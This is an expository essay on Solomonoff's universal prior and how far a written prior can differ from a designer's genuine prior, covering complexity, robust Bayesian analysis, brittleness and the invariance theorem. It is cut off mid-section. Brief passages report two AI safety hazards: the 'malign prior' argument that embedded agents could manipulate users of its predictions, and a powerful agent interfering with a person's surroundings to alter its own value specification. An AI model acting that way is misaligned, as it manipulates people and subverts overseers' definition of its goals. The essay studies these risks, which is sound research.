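# Can a written-down universal prior stand in for an agent's real priors?

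## What is a universal prior, and how could a designer get one wrong?

A universal prior is a rule that assigns a probability, before any evidence, to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Short programs get more probability than long ones. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 as the core of a general theory of prediction, and computer scientists still use it to model ideal learning by a reasoner who starts with no particular knowledge.

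The universal prior also has a use in AI safety research. Anyone who builds an AI that reasons from prior probabilities must supply them as a formula or a program, and nobody's own beliefs come in that form. The designer's genuine prior consists of the probabilities they actually hold, or would endorse on reflection. The AI gets a written prior, an explicit definition that a machine can use. The two will differ, and any difference is a mis-specification. A universal prior looks like a good candidate for the written prior because it includes every computable hypothesis. Whether it can stand in for the genuine prior depends on the size of the mis-specification and, at least as much, on its kind.

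### Priors and updating

Suppose a device prints a row of 1s and 0s, and an observer considers only two hypotheses, that it always prints 1 or that it tosses a fair coin for each digit. The observer thinks devices that always print 1 are rare, and gives "always 1" a prior of 1/10 and the coin 9/10. The device then prints five 1s. The probability of that result is 1 under "always 1" and 1/32 under the coin. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies each prior by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The products are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.9 × 1/32 ≈ 0.028, so "always 1" is now about 78% likely and the coin 22%. To predict the sixth digit, the observer averages the two hypotheses' predictions using those weights, and this weighted average is called a mixture. The probability of another 1 is 0.78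 × 1 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89.

A more sceptical observer starts "always 1" at 1/100. After the same five digits, this person gives it only 24% and expects a 1 next with probability 0.62, so the prior still matters. After ten 1s, the first observer is at 99% and the sceptic at 91%. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe this fading influence of initial beliefs as the normal course of Bayesian learning, though they add that the starting beliefs matter in practice and should be chosen sensibly. If a third observer gave "always 1" a prior of exactly zero, even a million 1s would leave it at zero, because zero times anything is zero. Much of the argument about universal priors is over which errors can be corrected by more evidence, like the sceptic's low prior, and which can't, like the prior of zero.

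### Programs as hypotheses

The list of two hypotheses was arbitrary. Solomonoff proposed putting everything computable on the list. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue on a website about AI alignment, describes the method as predicting a sequence by Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. A distribution is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this class includes essentially every environment that science has described, because scientific models consist of precise rules and an algorithm can follow precise rules.

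Programs need something to run on. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, and it serves here as the reference language in which to measure how simple a hypothesis is. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two strings of a thousand digits. One is a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line program can print. The other is random, and the shortest program for it has to contain the whole string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), makes this exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the chosen universal machine U print x:

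K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The same definition extends to hypotheses, since a program can write out a hypothesis too. The universal prior gives a hypothesis h the weight 2^(−K(h)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, and no computable hypothesis gets zero. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a compromise between Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation consistent with the evidence and William of Ockham's maxim to keep only the simplest.

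An equivalent way to write the prior, up to a constant factor, skips the hypotheses and adds up programs directly. The probability of seeing data that begin with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out those that merely add idle bits to a shorter one. The powers of two look less arbitrary with a coin in hand. Toss a fair coin for every bit of the machine's input, and the chance of producing one particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). M(x) is therefore the probability that the machine, fed with pure noise, prints something that starts with x.

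A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a machine has just three programs that print anything.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Share after 11 | Share after 110 | Share after 11010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 = 128/1024 | 1111111… | 79.5% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 = 32/1024 | 1101101… | 19.9% | 97.0% | 0 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1101001… | 0.6% | 3.0% | 100% |

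The weights come from counting. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits. The machine stops reading once it has a complete program, so A followed by any seven bits behaves like A, and A accounts for 128 of the strings. B accounts for 32 and C for one. Treating all the strings as equally likely therefore gives the short program A 128 times the weight of the long program C, even without any built-in preference for simplicity.

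All three outputs begin with 11, so M(11) is 161/1024, or about 0.157. Most of that comes from A, and in general the shortest program contributes so much that M(x) is close to 2^(−K(x)). After 11, the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 128/161, about 80%. Because each program prints a fixed output, learning consists only of eliminating programs that don't match the data. If the third digit is 0, A is eliminated and B holds 32/33 of the remaining weight. If the fifth digit is also 0, B is eliminated and C, which began with 1/161 of the weight, holds all of it.

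### Why nobody can compute it exactly

Real universal machines have infinitely many programs. Some never finish, and others run for a very long time before printing anything. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell in advance which programs will stop, so nobody can compute M(x) by waiting for all the contributions to come in. One can still approximate the prior from below, which means running every program a few steps at a time, in rotation, and adding 2^(−length) to a running total whenever another program's output turns out to begin with x. The total only rises, and it comes as close as one likes to the true value, but one can never tell how far below that value it still is.

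In the toy case, suppose that B is slow. For the first hour, the running total for 11 is 129/1024, from A and C alone, and it rises to 161/1024 when B produces its output. A prediction divides one running total by another, so it can fall as well as rise. During the first hour, the estimated chance of a third 1 is 128/129, over 99%, but it falls to about 80% once B's output is counted. The current estimate of a conditional probability is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value.

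The probabilities may also sum to less than one. In the toy case, 863 of the 1,024 input strings print nothing, so their share of the coin-toss probability goes to no data at all. Probability is also lost when a program prints 11 and then nothing more, because it adds to M(11) but not to M(110) or M(111), which together get less than M(11). The probabilities can't sum to more than one, because no complete program is the beginning of another, so a sequence of coin tosses can match at most one program. Mathematicians call such an object a semi-measure. Dividing by the remaining total, 161/1024 in the toy case, would restore an ordinary probability distribution. On a real universal machine, however, that total is uncomputable, and after the division the probabilities are no longer guaranteed to be approachable from below.

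Rathmanner and Hutter concede all this and defend the prior as a gold standard, in the way that searching a full game tree defines perfect chess even though no computer could complete the search. That is a reasonable defence of an ideal, but a designer can't install the ideal in a machine and has to examine whatever prior goes in instead.

### Why alignment theorists wanted a prior in writing

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) also used a comparison with chess to argue for formal definitions. Their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, starts from the premise that testing alone can't establish that a system much cleverer than its testers will behave well. Designers also need to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve. Claude Shannon gave chess programmers that knowledge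 in 1950 with an idealised account of the game. It didn't yield a practical program, but it showed programmers what their shortcuts were approximating.

Defining the best general agent as the one whose actions would lead to the highest expected value leaves gaps that are easy to overlook, because "expected" depends on a prior that the definition doesn't specify. Soares and Fallenstein ask which possible worlds the evaluation covers, what distribution over those worlds it uses, and how it scores the agent in each. Solomonoff's theory answers all three questions in a simplified setting. It covers all computable worlds, uses a distribution that favours simplicity, and scores the agent on predicting the next observation. Marcus Hutter extended this answer from prediction to behaviour with AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions under the same kind of prior.

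Another reason came from the problem of specifying an AI's goals. Around 2011, Paul Christiano, now a well-known alignment researcher, was looking for ways to define those goals mathematically. Human values are hard to list, so he tried to define them indirectly, as whatever a particular person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) described the result as the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", but said he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

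The universal prior offered a way to specify the person mathematically. A commenter on the forum post *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* summarised the method as giving the AI a long string of bits that a human produced and having it find the most likely program behind the string, according to the universal prior. That program should work much like an upload of the human. Another forum post, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, went further and proposed working out which computations correspond to a happy brain, then instructing an AI to raise the universal prior's probability for them. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its prior to pick a whole policy and does not revise the choice as it learns.) The post calls the idea scary because well-meaning people might use it and lose much of what humans value.

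In constructions like these, the prior is part of the agent's goal as well as a guide to its beliefs, and a mistake in it need not show up as a failed prediction that later data could correct. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described how such a mistake might arise. If the universe runs on short deterministic laws, the best specification of someone's behaviour may consist mostly of those laws and tell us little about the person. Worse, an agent with far more computing power might simulate the whole procedure, foresee its answer, and interfere with the person's surroundings to change that answer.

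In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a forum discussion of the 2012 proposal, one participant generally defended the scheme but found one part sketchy, that the AI would observe the world and draw mathematical inferences from the assumption that its environment came from a universal distribution. Another asked whether the AI should assume this at all, and whether the simulated human could supply the right distribution instead. The reply was that nobody knew what the distribution should range over, or even whether probability distributions were the right tool, and that the first AI would need principles that were good enough to start with and could be corrected later. Getting the distribution from the simulated human is also circular, because the AI needs a prior to work out what that human would say. These were informal remarks, unsupported by a theorem, and they include no estimate of how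 much damage a wrong distribution would do.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a later piece from Christiano's blog on AI control, tries to avoid the commitment. The designer writes down neither a prior nor a theory of choice, and instead defines an action's value as how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat. The approach avoids the philosophical risk of fixing one definition too early, but a working AI still needs probabilities from somewhere to estimate the consequences of its actions.

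### Four kinds of mis-specification

It is hard to check a written universal prior against an agent's real priors, because nobody can compute the universal prior and the real ones have never been written out. The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked what probabilities the formula assigns to possibilities such as our living in a simulation, or in a universe with no creator that simply runs on physics. Without knowing those probabilities, a designer can't compare them with his own. He can still classify the ways the two priors could differ, which is useful because the remedies have little in common.

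The written prior may contain the right hypotheses but give them the wrong weights. Program lengths depend on the universal machine, and on a different machine B might take three bits and A five. After 11, the toy mixture would then give a third 1 a probability of 20% instead of 80%. Rathmanner and Hutter grant that for any string, however complex, there is some universal machine on which its complexity is 1, though they regard such machines as contrived and the difficulty as a nuisance. Philosophers take the problem more seriously. Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, imagines a language in which only fairies have short descriptions. Anyone who measured simplicity in it would begin with high confidence in fairies and very little in anything else. He points out that we would like to use the language that carves nature at its joints, but finding that language is one of the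 main purposes of inquiry, so we can't demand it at the outset. He suggests using a language that fits human nature as communicators. That would plausibly bring the written prior nearer to the genuine one, but it is still some way from a definition that one could give to a machine. The damage is limited in the long run by a theorem that changing the universal machine changes all complexities by at most a constant, so the weight of a computable hypothesis never falls to zero.

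A prior that leaves out a hypothesis gives it probability zero. If the designer caps programs at eight bits to save effort, C is excluded. If the device then prints 11010, the written prior has given probability zero to what actually happened, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. For hypotheses that somebody thinks of later, Rathmanner and Hutter propose assigning the weight 2^(−K) that the hypothesis would have had from the start, then updating it on the old evidence. This works well if someone notices the omission, but it doesn't help with worlds that no program can describe, to which the full universal prior gives zero by construction. Some of these are harmless, such as a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, because computable numbers can approximate it as closely as one likes. Soares and Fallenstein worry about a different gap. Solomonoff's hypotheses all describe a world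 outside the agent, connected to it by a channel of observations, but a real AI is a physical process inside the world it reasons about. It needs hypotheses about worlds that contain it, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory definition of that set, or of a simplicity prior over it.

A computer can also produce wrong numbers from a correct formula. For example, B's late arrival left the prediction at 99% for an hour when the true value was 80%. More computing time fixes that error. With practical substitutes for the universal prior, it is harder to tell a computing error from a different prior. Levin complexity, which Rathmanner and Hutter describe, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that needs a million steps counts as about 20 bits longer than it is. Context tree weighting sums exactly and quickly over a much smaller family of models.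 Levin complexity in effect changes the weights, and context tree weighting leaves out hypotheses, so more computing time doesn't turn either one back into the universal prior.

The last kind, in which the designer takes into account facts that the formula leaves out, would remain even if someone could evaluate the formula perfectly. Background knowledge is the milder case. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest either putting the knowledge at the front of the data, as though the agent had observed it, or measuring each hypothesis by the length of its shortest program when the machine gets the knowledge as extra input. Logical facts, which computation or proof alone can settle, are harder to include. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated mechanism that sends a ball out through one of two chutes. A person may know every part of the mechanism and still be unsure which chute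 the ball will take, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, since it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of each hypothesis. The universal prior makes the same assumption. It assigns probabilities to strings of observations but not to sentences of arithmetic, to which a designer may assign quite definite odds.

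Anthropic updates are changes of belief that someone makes because they are a certain kind of observer, or because a certain kind of reasoner is being run in their situation. When these updates are involved, it can be hard to say whether the written prior is wrong. Christiano later argued that the universal prior is "malign" because some of its programs contain agents with an interest in manipulating whoever relies on its predictions. The post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* starts from a sceptic's reply. If the universal prior is right to give serious weight to being inside somebody's simulation, then we should too, and there is no attack. The post's author held that view for some time, then moved somewhat away from it. If the sceptic is right, the designer's real prior, properly thought through, would agree with the formula, and the strange predictions would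 not be a mis-specification. If the sceptic is wrong, a better approximation of the universal prior would only reproduce the fault more accurately.

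## What would it mean for the written prior to be close enough?

Whether a written prior is close enough to an agent's real prior depends on what the real prior is and how we measure the distance between them. Nobody has a list of probabilities for every computable hypothesis, and two priors can be almost identical by one measure and infinitely far apart by another.

### What a genuine prior could be

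The simplest way to find out someone's prior is to ask. Statisticians call this elicitation and use it to bring an expert's knowledge into a Bayesian analysis. According to *elicito* (2025), a paper on elicitation software, a central difficulty is that experts' knowledge often relates only indirectly to the quantities that need priors. A doctor may have a good idea of how many patients in a hundred will recover, but no opinion about a coefficient in a regression equation. In predictive elicitation, the statistician therefore asks about outcomes and works back to a prior that would produce the expert's answers.

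Many priors can produce the same answers. Take the device from the earlier example, which prints 1s and 0s. An observer who gives "always 1" a prior of 1/10 and a fair coin 9/10 expects the first digit to be a 1 with probability 0.55. So does someone who is certain that the device tosses a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.55. After five 1s, the observer expects another with probability 0.89, while the other person still says 0.55. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove more generally that with three or more hypotheses, different priors can give an observation the same probability. Asking these two people what they would expect after a first 1 would tell them apart, because the observer would answer 0.59 and the other person 0.55. But a designer can answer only finitely many questions, and the universal prior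 covers infinitely many hypotheses.

One could instead infer people's priors from their choices. *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making* (2023) does this, partly because experts find probability concepts hard to learn and a prior obtained by questioning may not reflect how they think in real life. But choices depend on values as well as probabilities. An engineer who thinks a flood has a 2% chance and would cost 50 million will pay as much to prevent it as one who thinks it has a 1% chance and would cost 100 million. Choices also reveal little about hypotheses nobody has had to bet on, which include most of those in a universal prior. And if someone's choices are inconsistent, no single prior fits them all.

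The genuine prior could also be the probabilities that the designer would endorse after long reflection. This definition allows inconsistencies and careless answers to be corrected, and it's probably what a designer ought to care about. But it picks out a single prior only if reflection would end in the same place regardless of which arguments the designer considered first, and nobody knows whether it would. In practice, then, a designer can at best narrow the genuine prior down to a set. It is still useful to ask first what closeness would guarantee if the genuine prior were a single distribution.

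### Closeness as a ratio

Call the genuine prior g and the written prior w, and suppose that for every hypothesis h

a ≤ w(h)/g(h) ≤ b

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after some data D are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to D:

w(h₁|D)/w(h₂|D) = w(h₁)/w(h₂) × P(D|h₁)/P(D|h₂)

The same equation holds for g, with the same last factor, because each hypothesis makes the same predictions whichever prior it appears in. Dividing one equation by the other cancels that factor and leaves w(h₁)/g(h₁) divided by w(h₂)/g(h₂), which lies between a/b and b/a. The posterior odds under w and g therefore never differ by more than a factor of b/a, however much data comes in and however improbable it is. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) relies on a corresponding fact about sets of priors. A density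 ratio class contains every prior that, after rescaling, lies between a lower and an upper function, and updating every prior in the class on the same data produces another density ratio class.

One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so log₂(b/a) bits in the right direction make up the difference between the two priors. The sceptic in the earlier example gave "always 1" a prior of 1/100, where the first observer gave it 1/10. Dividing the sceptic's priors by the observer's gives 0.1 for "always 1" and 1.1 for the coin, so b/a is 11, or about 3.5 bits. Each 1 that the device prints doubles the odds of "always 1" against the coin, so the sceptic needs three or four more digits than the observer to reach similar odds.

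A factor of 11 still allows a large disagreement at any moment. If two odds for an event differ by a factor c, the corresponding probabilities differ by at most (√c − 1)/(√c + 1), which happens when they are symmetric around one half. For c = 11 the maximum is 0.54, and the two observers are very close to it after five digits, at 78% and 24%. If b/a were 1.1, their probabilities for an event could never differ by more than 0.024.

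The agent also has to receive the missing evidence. If two hypotheses agree about everything until next year, no data can separate them before then. An agent's own actions can also prevent it from seeing the evidence. For example, an agent whose dogmatic prior predicts disaster after any departure from a routine may never depart from it, and so never see evidence against the prediction. And if w leaves out a hypothesis that g includes, the ratio for that hypothesis is zero and no amount of evidence is enough.

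### Closeness as a difference

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the observer and the sceptic it is 0.09, the difference between 0.10 and 0.01. Error bounds often use KL divergence instead, which measures an expected number of extra bits, but total variation leads to a simple guarantee about decisions.

A policy is a complete plan, which specifies what the agent will do after every possible series of observations. Suppose that whichever policy the agent follows, the two priors' probabilities for what will happen differ by at most δ in total variation. It is enough for this that the weights on the hypotheses differ by at most δ, since averaging the same predictions can't enlarge the difference. Let every outcome have a utility between 0 and 1, and write W and G for a policy's expected utility under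 the written and the genuine prior. For any one policy, W and G differ by at most δ. The agent picks the policy p with the highest W, while the designer would have preferred the policy q with the highest G. Then

G(q) ≤ W(q) + δ ≤ W(p) + δ ≤ G(p) + 2δ

The outer steps use the closeness of the priors, and the middle step uses p being the best policy according to W. The agent therefore loses at most 2δ, as measured by the genuine prior. The full loss can occur. Suppose that δ = 0.001 and that, under the genuine prior, p is worth 0.500 and q is worth 0.502. If the written prior's value is 0.001 too high for p and 0.001 too low for q, the two policies tie at 0.501, and the agent may pick p and lose 0.002.

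The permitted loss grows with the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. If that gap is a million units, a δ of 0.001 allows a loss of 2,000 units, and with unbounded utilities there is no guarantee. The bound also applies to the policy as a whole, evaluated before any evidence has come in. That suits an updateless agent, which never revises its policy. A designer who wants to know how the agent will behave after an unusual event needs a different guarantee.

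### After a rare event

Suppose an AI runs a factory, and both priors give a certain alarm a 0.001 probability of going off. The alarm would certainly mean a fire under the genuine prior, but a faulty sensor under the written one. The priors agree about everything else, so their total variation distance is only 0.001. Once the alarm sounds, the distance rises to 1, the maximum. The AI ignores the alarm and, under the genuine prior, loses everything. The 2δ bound still holds, because a loss of 1 with probability 0.001 is an expected loss of 0.001.

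Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved a general limit on this effect: the distance between the posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between the priors, where Z is the probability that one of the priors gave to the data. Cvetković and Lie's bound is 1/Z when both priors gave the data the same probability. For the alarm, that bound allows a distance of 0.001/0.001 = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Cvetković and Lie also prove lower bounds. When both priors give the data the same probability, their lower bound is the prior distance multiplied by the ratio of the smallest probability that any hypothesis gives to the data to the average probability. This ratio is never more than 1, so the bound leaves open whether a particular difference will grow. Cvetković and Lie therefore go too far when they argue from their lower bounds that sensitivity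 to the prior will in general increase as the data become less probable.

Comparing the priors by ratio would have revealed their disagreement about the alarm in advance. Suppose that once the alarm sounds, the genuine prior gives a fire a probability of 99% and the written prior gives it 1%. The total variation distance between the priors is still just under 0.001, but b/a is 99 × 99, or about 9,800. Making up the difference would take about 13 bits of evidence, and a factory fire may not leave time to collect them.

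Long records are rare events too. A fair coin produces any particular series of 20 tosses with a probability of about one in a million, so a bound that divides by Z soon becomes useless even if nothing remarkable has happened. Sprungk explains how more data can drive the posteriors of two nearby priors apart. For example, let g spread its probability evenly over all possible biases of a coin, while w leaves out the biases between 0.4995 and 0.5005, so that the distance between them is 0.001. If the coin is fair, more and more tosses concentrate g's posterior on 0.5 and w's on the edges of the gap, and the distance between the posteriors approaches 1. The harm is slight, because their probabilities that the next toss will be a 1 still differ by only about 0.0005. A designer should therefore measure distances between predictions that affect decisions, as well as between the weights on hypotheses.

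### Using a neighbourhood of priors

Since a designer can at best narrow the genuine prior down to a set, they could keep the whole set, as in robust Bayesian analysis, a long-established method in statistics. The statistician chooses a class of acceptable priors, updates them all, and reports the highest and lowest posterior probabilities. If the range is narrow, it doesn't matter which of the priors is the genuine one.

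A common choice is the ε-contamination class, which contains every prior that gives weight 1 − ε to a reference prior and weight ε to any other distribution. Suppose the reference is the first observer's prior, ε is 1%, and hypotheses on which the device prints some fixed string are allowed. The exact formulas that Sprungk quotes from earlier work then give a posterior probability of between 72% and 80% for "always 1" after five 1s, which is tolerable.

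Now suppose that the device prints 20 irregular digits. Under the reference prior, it is certain that the device is tossing a coin. Across the class, however, the probability of the coin can be as low as 0.0085%. The prior that gives this minimum puts its whole 1% on a device built to print exactly those 20 digits. Such a device was certain to print them, while a coin had a one in a million chance of producing them. Allowing for a 1% error anywhere therefore makes the range too wide to be useful.

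### Bayesian brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved that such failures are very general. They begin with a case where a wrong prior does no lasting harm. A bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random, and it lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the odd one is about 0.91, and someone who thought there were only 100 coins would get nearly the same answer. Someone who thought there were a million would need about 13 more heads to reach a similar probability.

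They found the opposite for continuous data, such as measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. Under weak conditions, if the measurements are fine enough, an arbitrarily small change to a model in total variation can produce any posterior estimate within the range that the original model allowed. More data doesn't help with this sensitivity, which they call brittleness.

Their simplest example uses a single measurement, at 0.5, to estimate the average of an unknown distribution. The first model contains a family of distributions, some concentrated near 0 and others near 1, and its estimate after the measurement is 0.5. The second model is the same except in a tiny interval around 0.5, where it divides the density of every distribution by a billion, apart from those most concentrated near 1. The models hardly differ in total variation, but under the second, the measurement almost certainly came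 from a distribution concentrated near 1, so the estimate is close to 1. Exempting the distributions most concentrated near 0 instead would bring the estimate close to 0.

Another of their results bears on elicitation. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel 2015), a later summary, states that inference is robust when finitely many numbers describe the whole class of priors, but that the range of posterior estimates is as wide as possible when only finitely many features of the prior are fixed. A designer who has answered a finite list of questions is in the second position. In one case, the prior specifies only how the unknown average is distributed, so its initial estimate is 0.5. Their formula guarantees that, after one measurement accurate to a millionth, some permitted prior gives an estimate of at least 0.90. If the prior also specifies the average square, the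 guaranteed figure at that accuracy falls to about 0.26. This is below the initial estimate, so it doesn't indicate brittleness, but finer measurement brings the brittleness back. Answering more questions may therefore help if the precision of the data stays fixed.

Owhadi and colleagues also tried to exclude the notches by requiring every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. They estimated the chance that a draw exceeds 0.75, in a case where the highest prior estimate was 0.5. With α = 1, the posterior estimates equal the prior ones, so the method is robust but learns nothing. With α = 2 the highest posterior estimate is 0.8, and with α = 10 it is 0.99. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. This is compatible with the guarantee from ratios, because their requirement limits the hypotheses' predictions and leaves the prior weights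 almost free, whereas the ratio guarantee limits the weights and leaves the predictions free.

### Do the worst priors matter?

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the theorems but deny that they are relevant. In one of their examples, four measurements between 0.15 and 0.40 give an estimate of 0.26, when the true value is 0.30. To push the estimate up to 0.99, one has to put notches at all four measurements for every lower value. The remaining hypotheses give such low measurements a probability of about 10⁻³⁸, and are favored only because the others give them zero. Nobody would know where to put the notches before seeing the data, or believe in them afterwards.

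The same reply works for the device. Someone who fixes a prior in advance can't know which of about a million 20-digit strings will come up. If they spread the prior's 1% evenly over devices, one built to print each string, the coin keeps a posterior probability of 98.9%. The 2δ bound covers this situation because it fixes both priors first and then averages over the data. It no longer applies if a designer adjusts the written prior after looking at the data.

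Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out the whole method. That is a fair defence of their theorems about robust Bayesian analysis, but it doesn't show that a prior written down in good faith is likely to contain such notches. A commenter in *comments on when bayesian inference shatters* calls any measure of closeness "silly" if it treats notched and unnotched priors as close, but admits to having no mathematical expression for the right measure. Ratio closeness is a reasonable candidate, since it counts cutting a probability by a factor of a billion as a difference of about 30 bits.

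The statistician Michael Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, objects to the use of the continuum. He argues that every statistical problem is finite because real measurements have limited accuracy, so a paradox that vanishes in the finite case casts doubt on the mathematical set-up. He adds that a wide range of estimates means little if the class of priors was too large. But finiteness alone doesn't resolve the issue, since 20 binary digits were enough to cause trouble for the device. More practically, he suggests checking for conflict between the prior and the data, because inferences are most sensitive to the prior when the truth lies in its tails.

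Another remedy is to condition on the data having been close to what was observed, instead of exactly equal to it, as Miller and Dunson (2015) do in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. In their example, a coin is fair but recording errors make heads come up 51% of the time. Ordinary updating eventually rejects the fair coin. Their method, set to tolerate errors of about two percentage points, never gives the data more weight than 1,250 tosses would have, and continues to favour the fair coin. The drawback is that it never gives certainty, even when the records are perfect.

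The complaint about tuned priors does not apply to one of the examples in Owhadi and colleagues. Suppose the written prior leaves out the true distribution and everything near it, while the genuine prior gives that region a weight of ε. The two priors are at most ε apart in total variation, and neither was chosen by looking at the data. As data accumulate, the genuine prior's posterior converges on the truth, while the written prior's posterior stays at least a fixed distance away. The genuine prior gave this outcome a probability of only ε, so the 2δ bound holds, but the bound does little to help a designer when the outcome occurs. A finite b/a rules this case out because both priors must then include the same hypotheses.

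## Why does the choice of universal machine matter so little for prediction?

Changing the universal machine changes the weights of hypotheses across the whole prior, so it is a good test case for mis-specification. Suppose a designer's beliefs matched the universal prior on one machine, but the AI received the universal prior on another. Nearly every weight could be wrong, but no computable hypothesis would be missing. The harm to prediction is bounded, and the proof takes only a few lines.

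### One translator for every program

Call the machines U and V. Since V is universal, it can run U's programs with the help of a translator, a program u that reads any U-program p placed after it and does what U would have done:

V(up) = U(p) for every p

An interpreter for Python written in C does the same job. Let u be c bits long. If the shortest program that makes U print x has K_U(x) bits, then putting u in front of it makes V print x with K_U(x) + c bits. V may have a shorter program of its own, so

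K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

A translator of d bits in the other direction gives K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + d. This is the invariance theorem. It is useful because c and d do not depend on x. Each translator stays the same whether x is a string of ten digits or a complete model of the weather.

The inequalities hold for hypotheses too. The universal prior gives a hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), so its weight on V is between 2^(−c) and 2^d times its weight on U. If both translators are 100 bits long, this factor lies between 2^(−100) and 2^100. The number b/a from the previous section, which limits how far the odds between two hypotheses can differ from one machine to the other, is then 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60.

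For example, suppose that h₁ takes 300 bits on U and h₂ takes 310, so the prior odds on U are about a thousand to one for h₁. In the worst case, h₁ takes 400 bits on V and h₂ only 210, so the prior odds on V are 2^190 to one for h₂. After 200 bits of evidence for h₁, the odds on V match the prior odds on U. If h₁ is a device that always prints 1 and h₂ is a fair coin, a run of 200 ones provides that evidence. If h₁ is instead a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.6, each toss gives about 0.029 bits on average, so it takes about 6,900 tosses. With a probability of 0.51, it takes about 690,000.

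### From weights to a limit on total error

The same translator links the two machines' predictions. Feed V with coin tosses. With probability 2^(−c), the first c tosses happen to spell out u, and from then on V behaves exactly like U fed with coin tosses. Therefore

M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_U(x)

for every string x. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, reach this result by summing over programs. Mathematicians say that M_V dominates M_U, meaning that it gives every outcome at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M_U gives it. A universal mixture also dominates every computable distribution μ, with the fraction 2^(−K(μ)), simply because it contains μ with that weight.

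To turn domination into a limit on errors, charge a predictor −log₂ p bits whenever a digit arrives to which it had given probability p. A probability of one half costs one bit, 1/1024 costs ten, and certainty in the right digit costs nothing. Probabilities of successive digits multiply, so the charges add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole series. The mixture's total charge therefore exceeds μ's by

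log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ)

The philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg sets out this proof in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a critical survey of the theory. The inequality holds for every series, however long, whether or not μ is the true source.

Suppose a device prints a fixed sequence whose rule takes 50 bits on U. The rule predicts every digit with certainty, so its log loss is zero, and the mixture's total log loss is at most 50 bits however long the sequence runs. Each time the mixture gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, its log loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 50 times. On V the rule takes at most 150 bits, so the limit rises to 150 times.

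Solomonoff proved a version for random sources in 1978. Let e be the difference, at a given digit, between the probabilities of a 1 according to the mixture and according to the true source μ. The expected difference in their charges at that digit is a KL divergence, which (in natural logarithms) is never less than 2e². Adding up over all digits gives

expected value of Σ 2e² ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

Infinitely many errors can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero. If μ takes 50 bits to describe, the expected number of digits at which the mixture is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,730. The worse machine adds at most another 3,470 such digits.

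### Why two predictors merge

Solomonoff's bound covers the next digit, but a designer may care about distant events, such as whether the device will ever print a hundred 0s in a row. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that covers such events. If a distribution gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true source μ, then, with probability 1 under μ, the total variation distance between the two distributions' predictions for the entire future goes to zero as data accumulate.

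If μ is the true source, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) for the data so far never rises on average from one digit to the next, and a positive quantity with that property converges with probability 1. The limit is above zero because domination keeps the ratio from falling below 2^(−K(μ)). Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, M and μ must be giving nearly the same probability to whatever comes next, since any difference would change the ratio. The universal predictors on U and V both merge with μ in this way, so they also merge with each other.

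The two predictors can fail to converge, but only with probability zero. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. These sequences must be uncomputable, because both predictors succeed on every computable one. A more practical worry is that the theorem gives no number of digits after which the two predictors will be close.

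### Machines that favour grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone first examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". We can't rule out grue by calling it more complicated, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" as a basic word would need a date to define "green".

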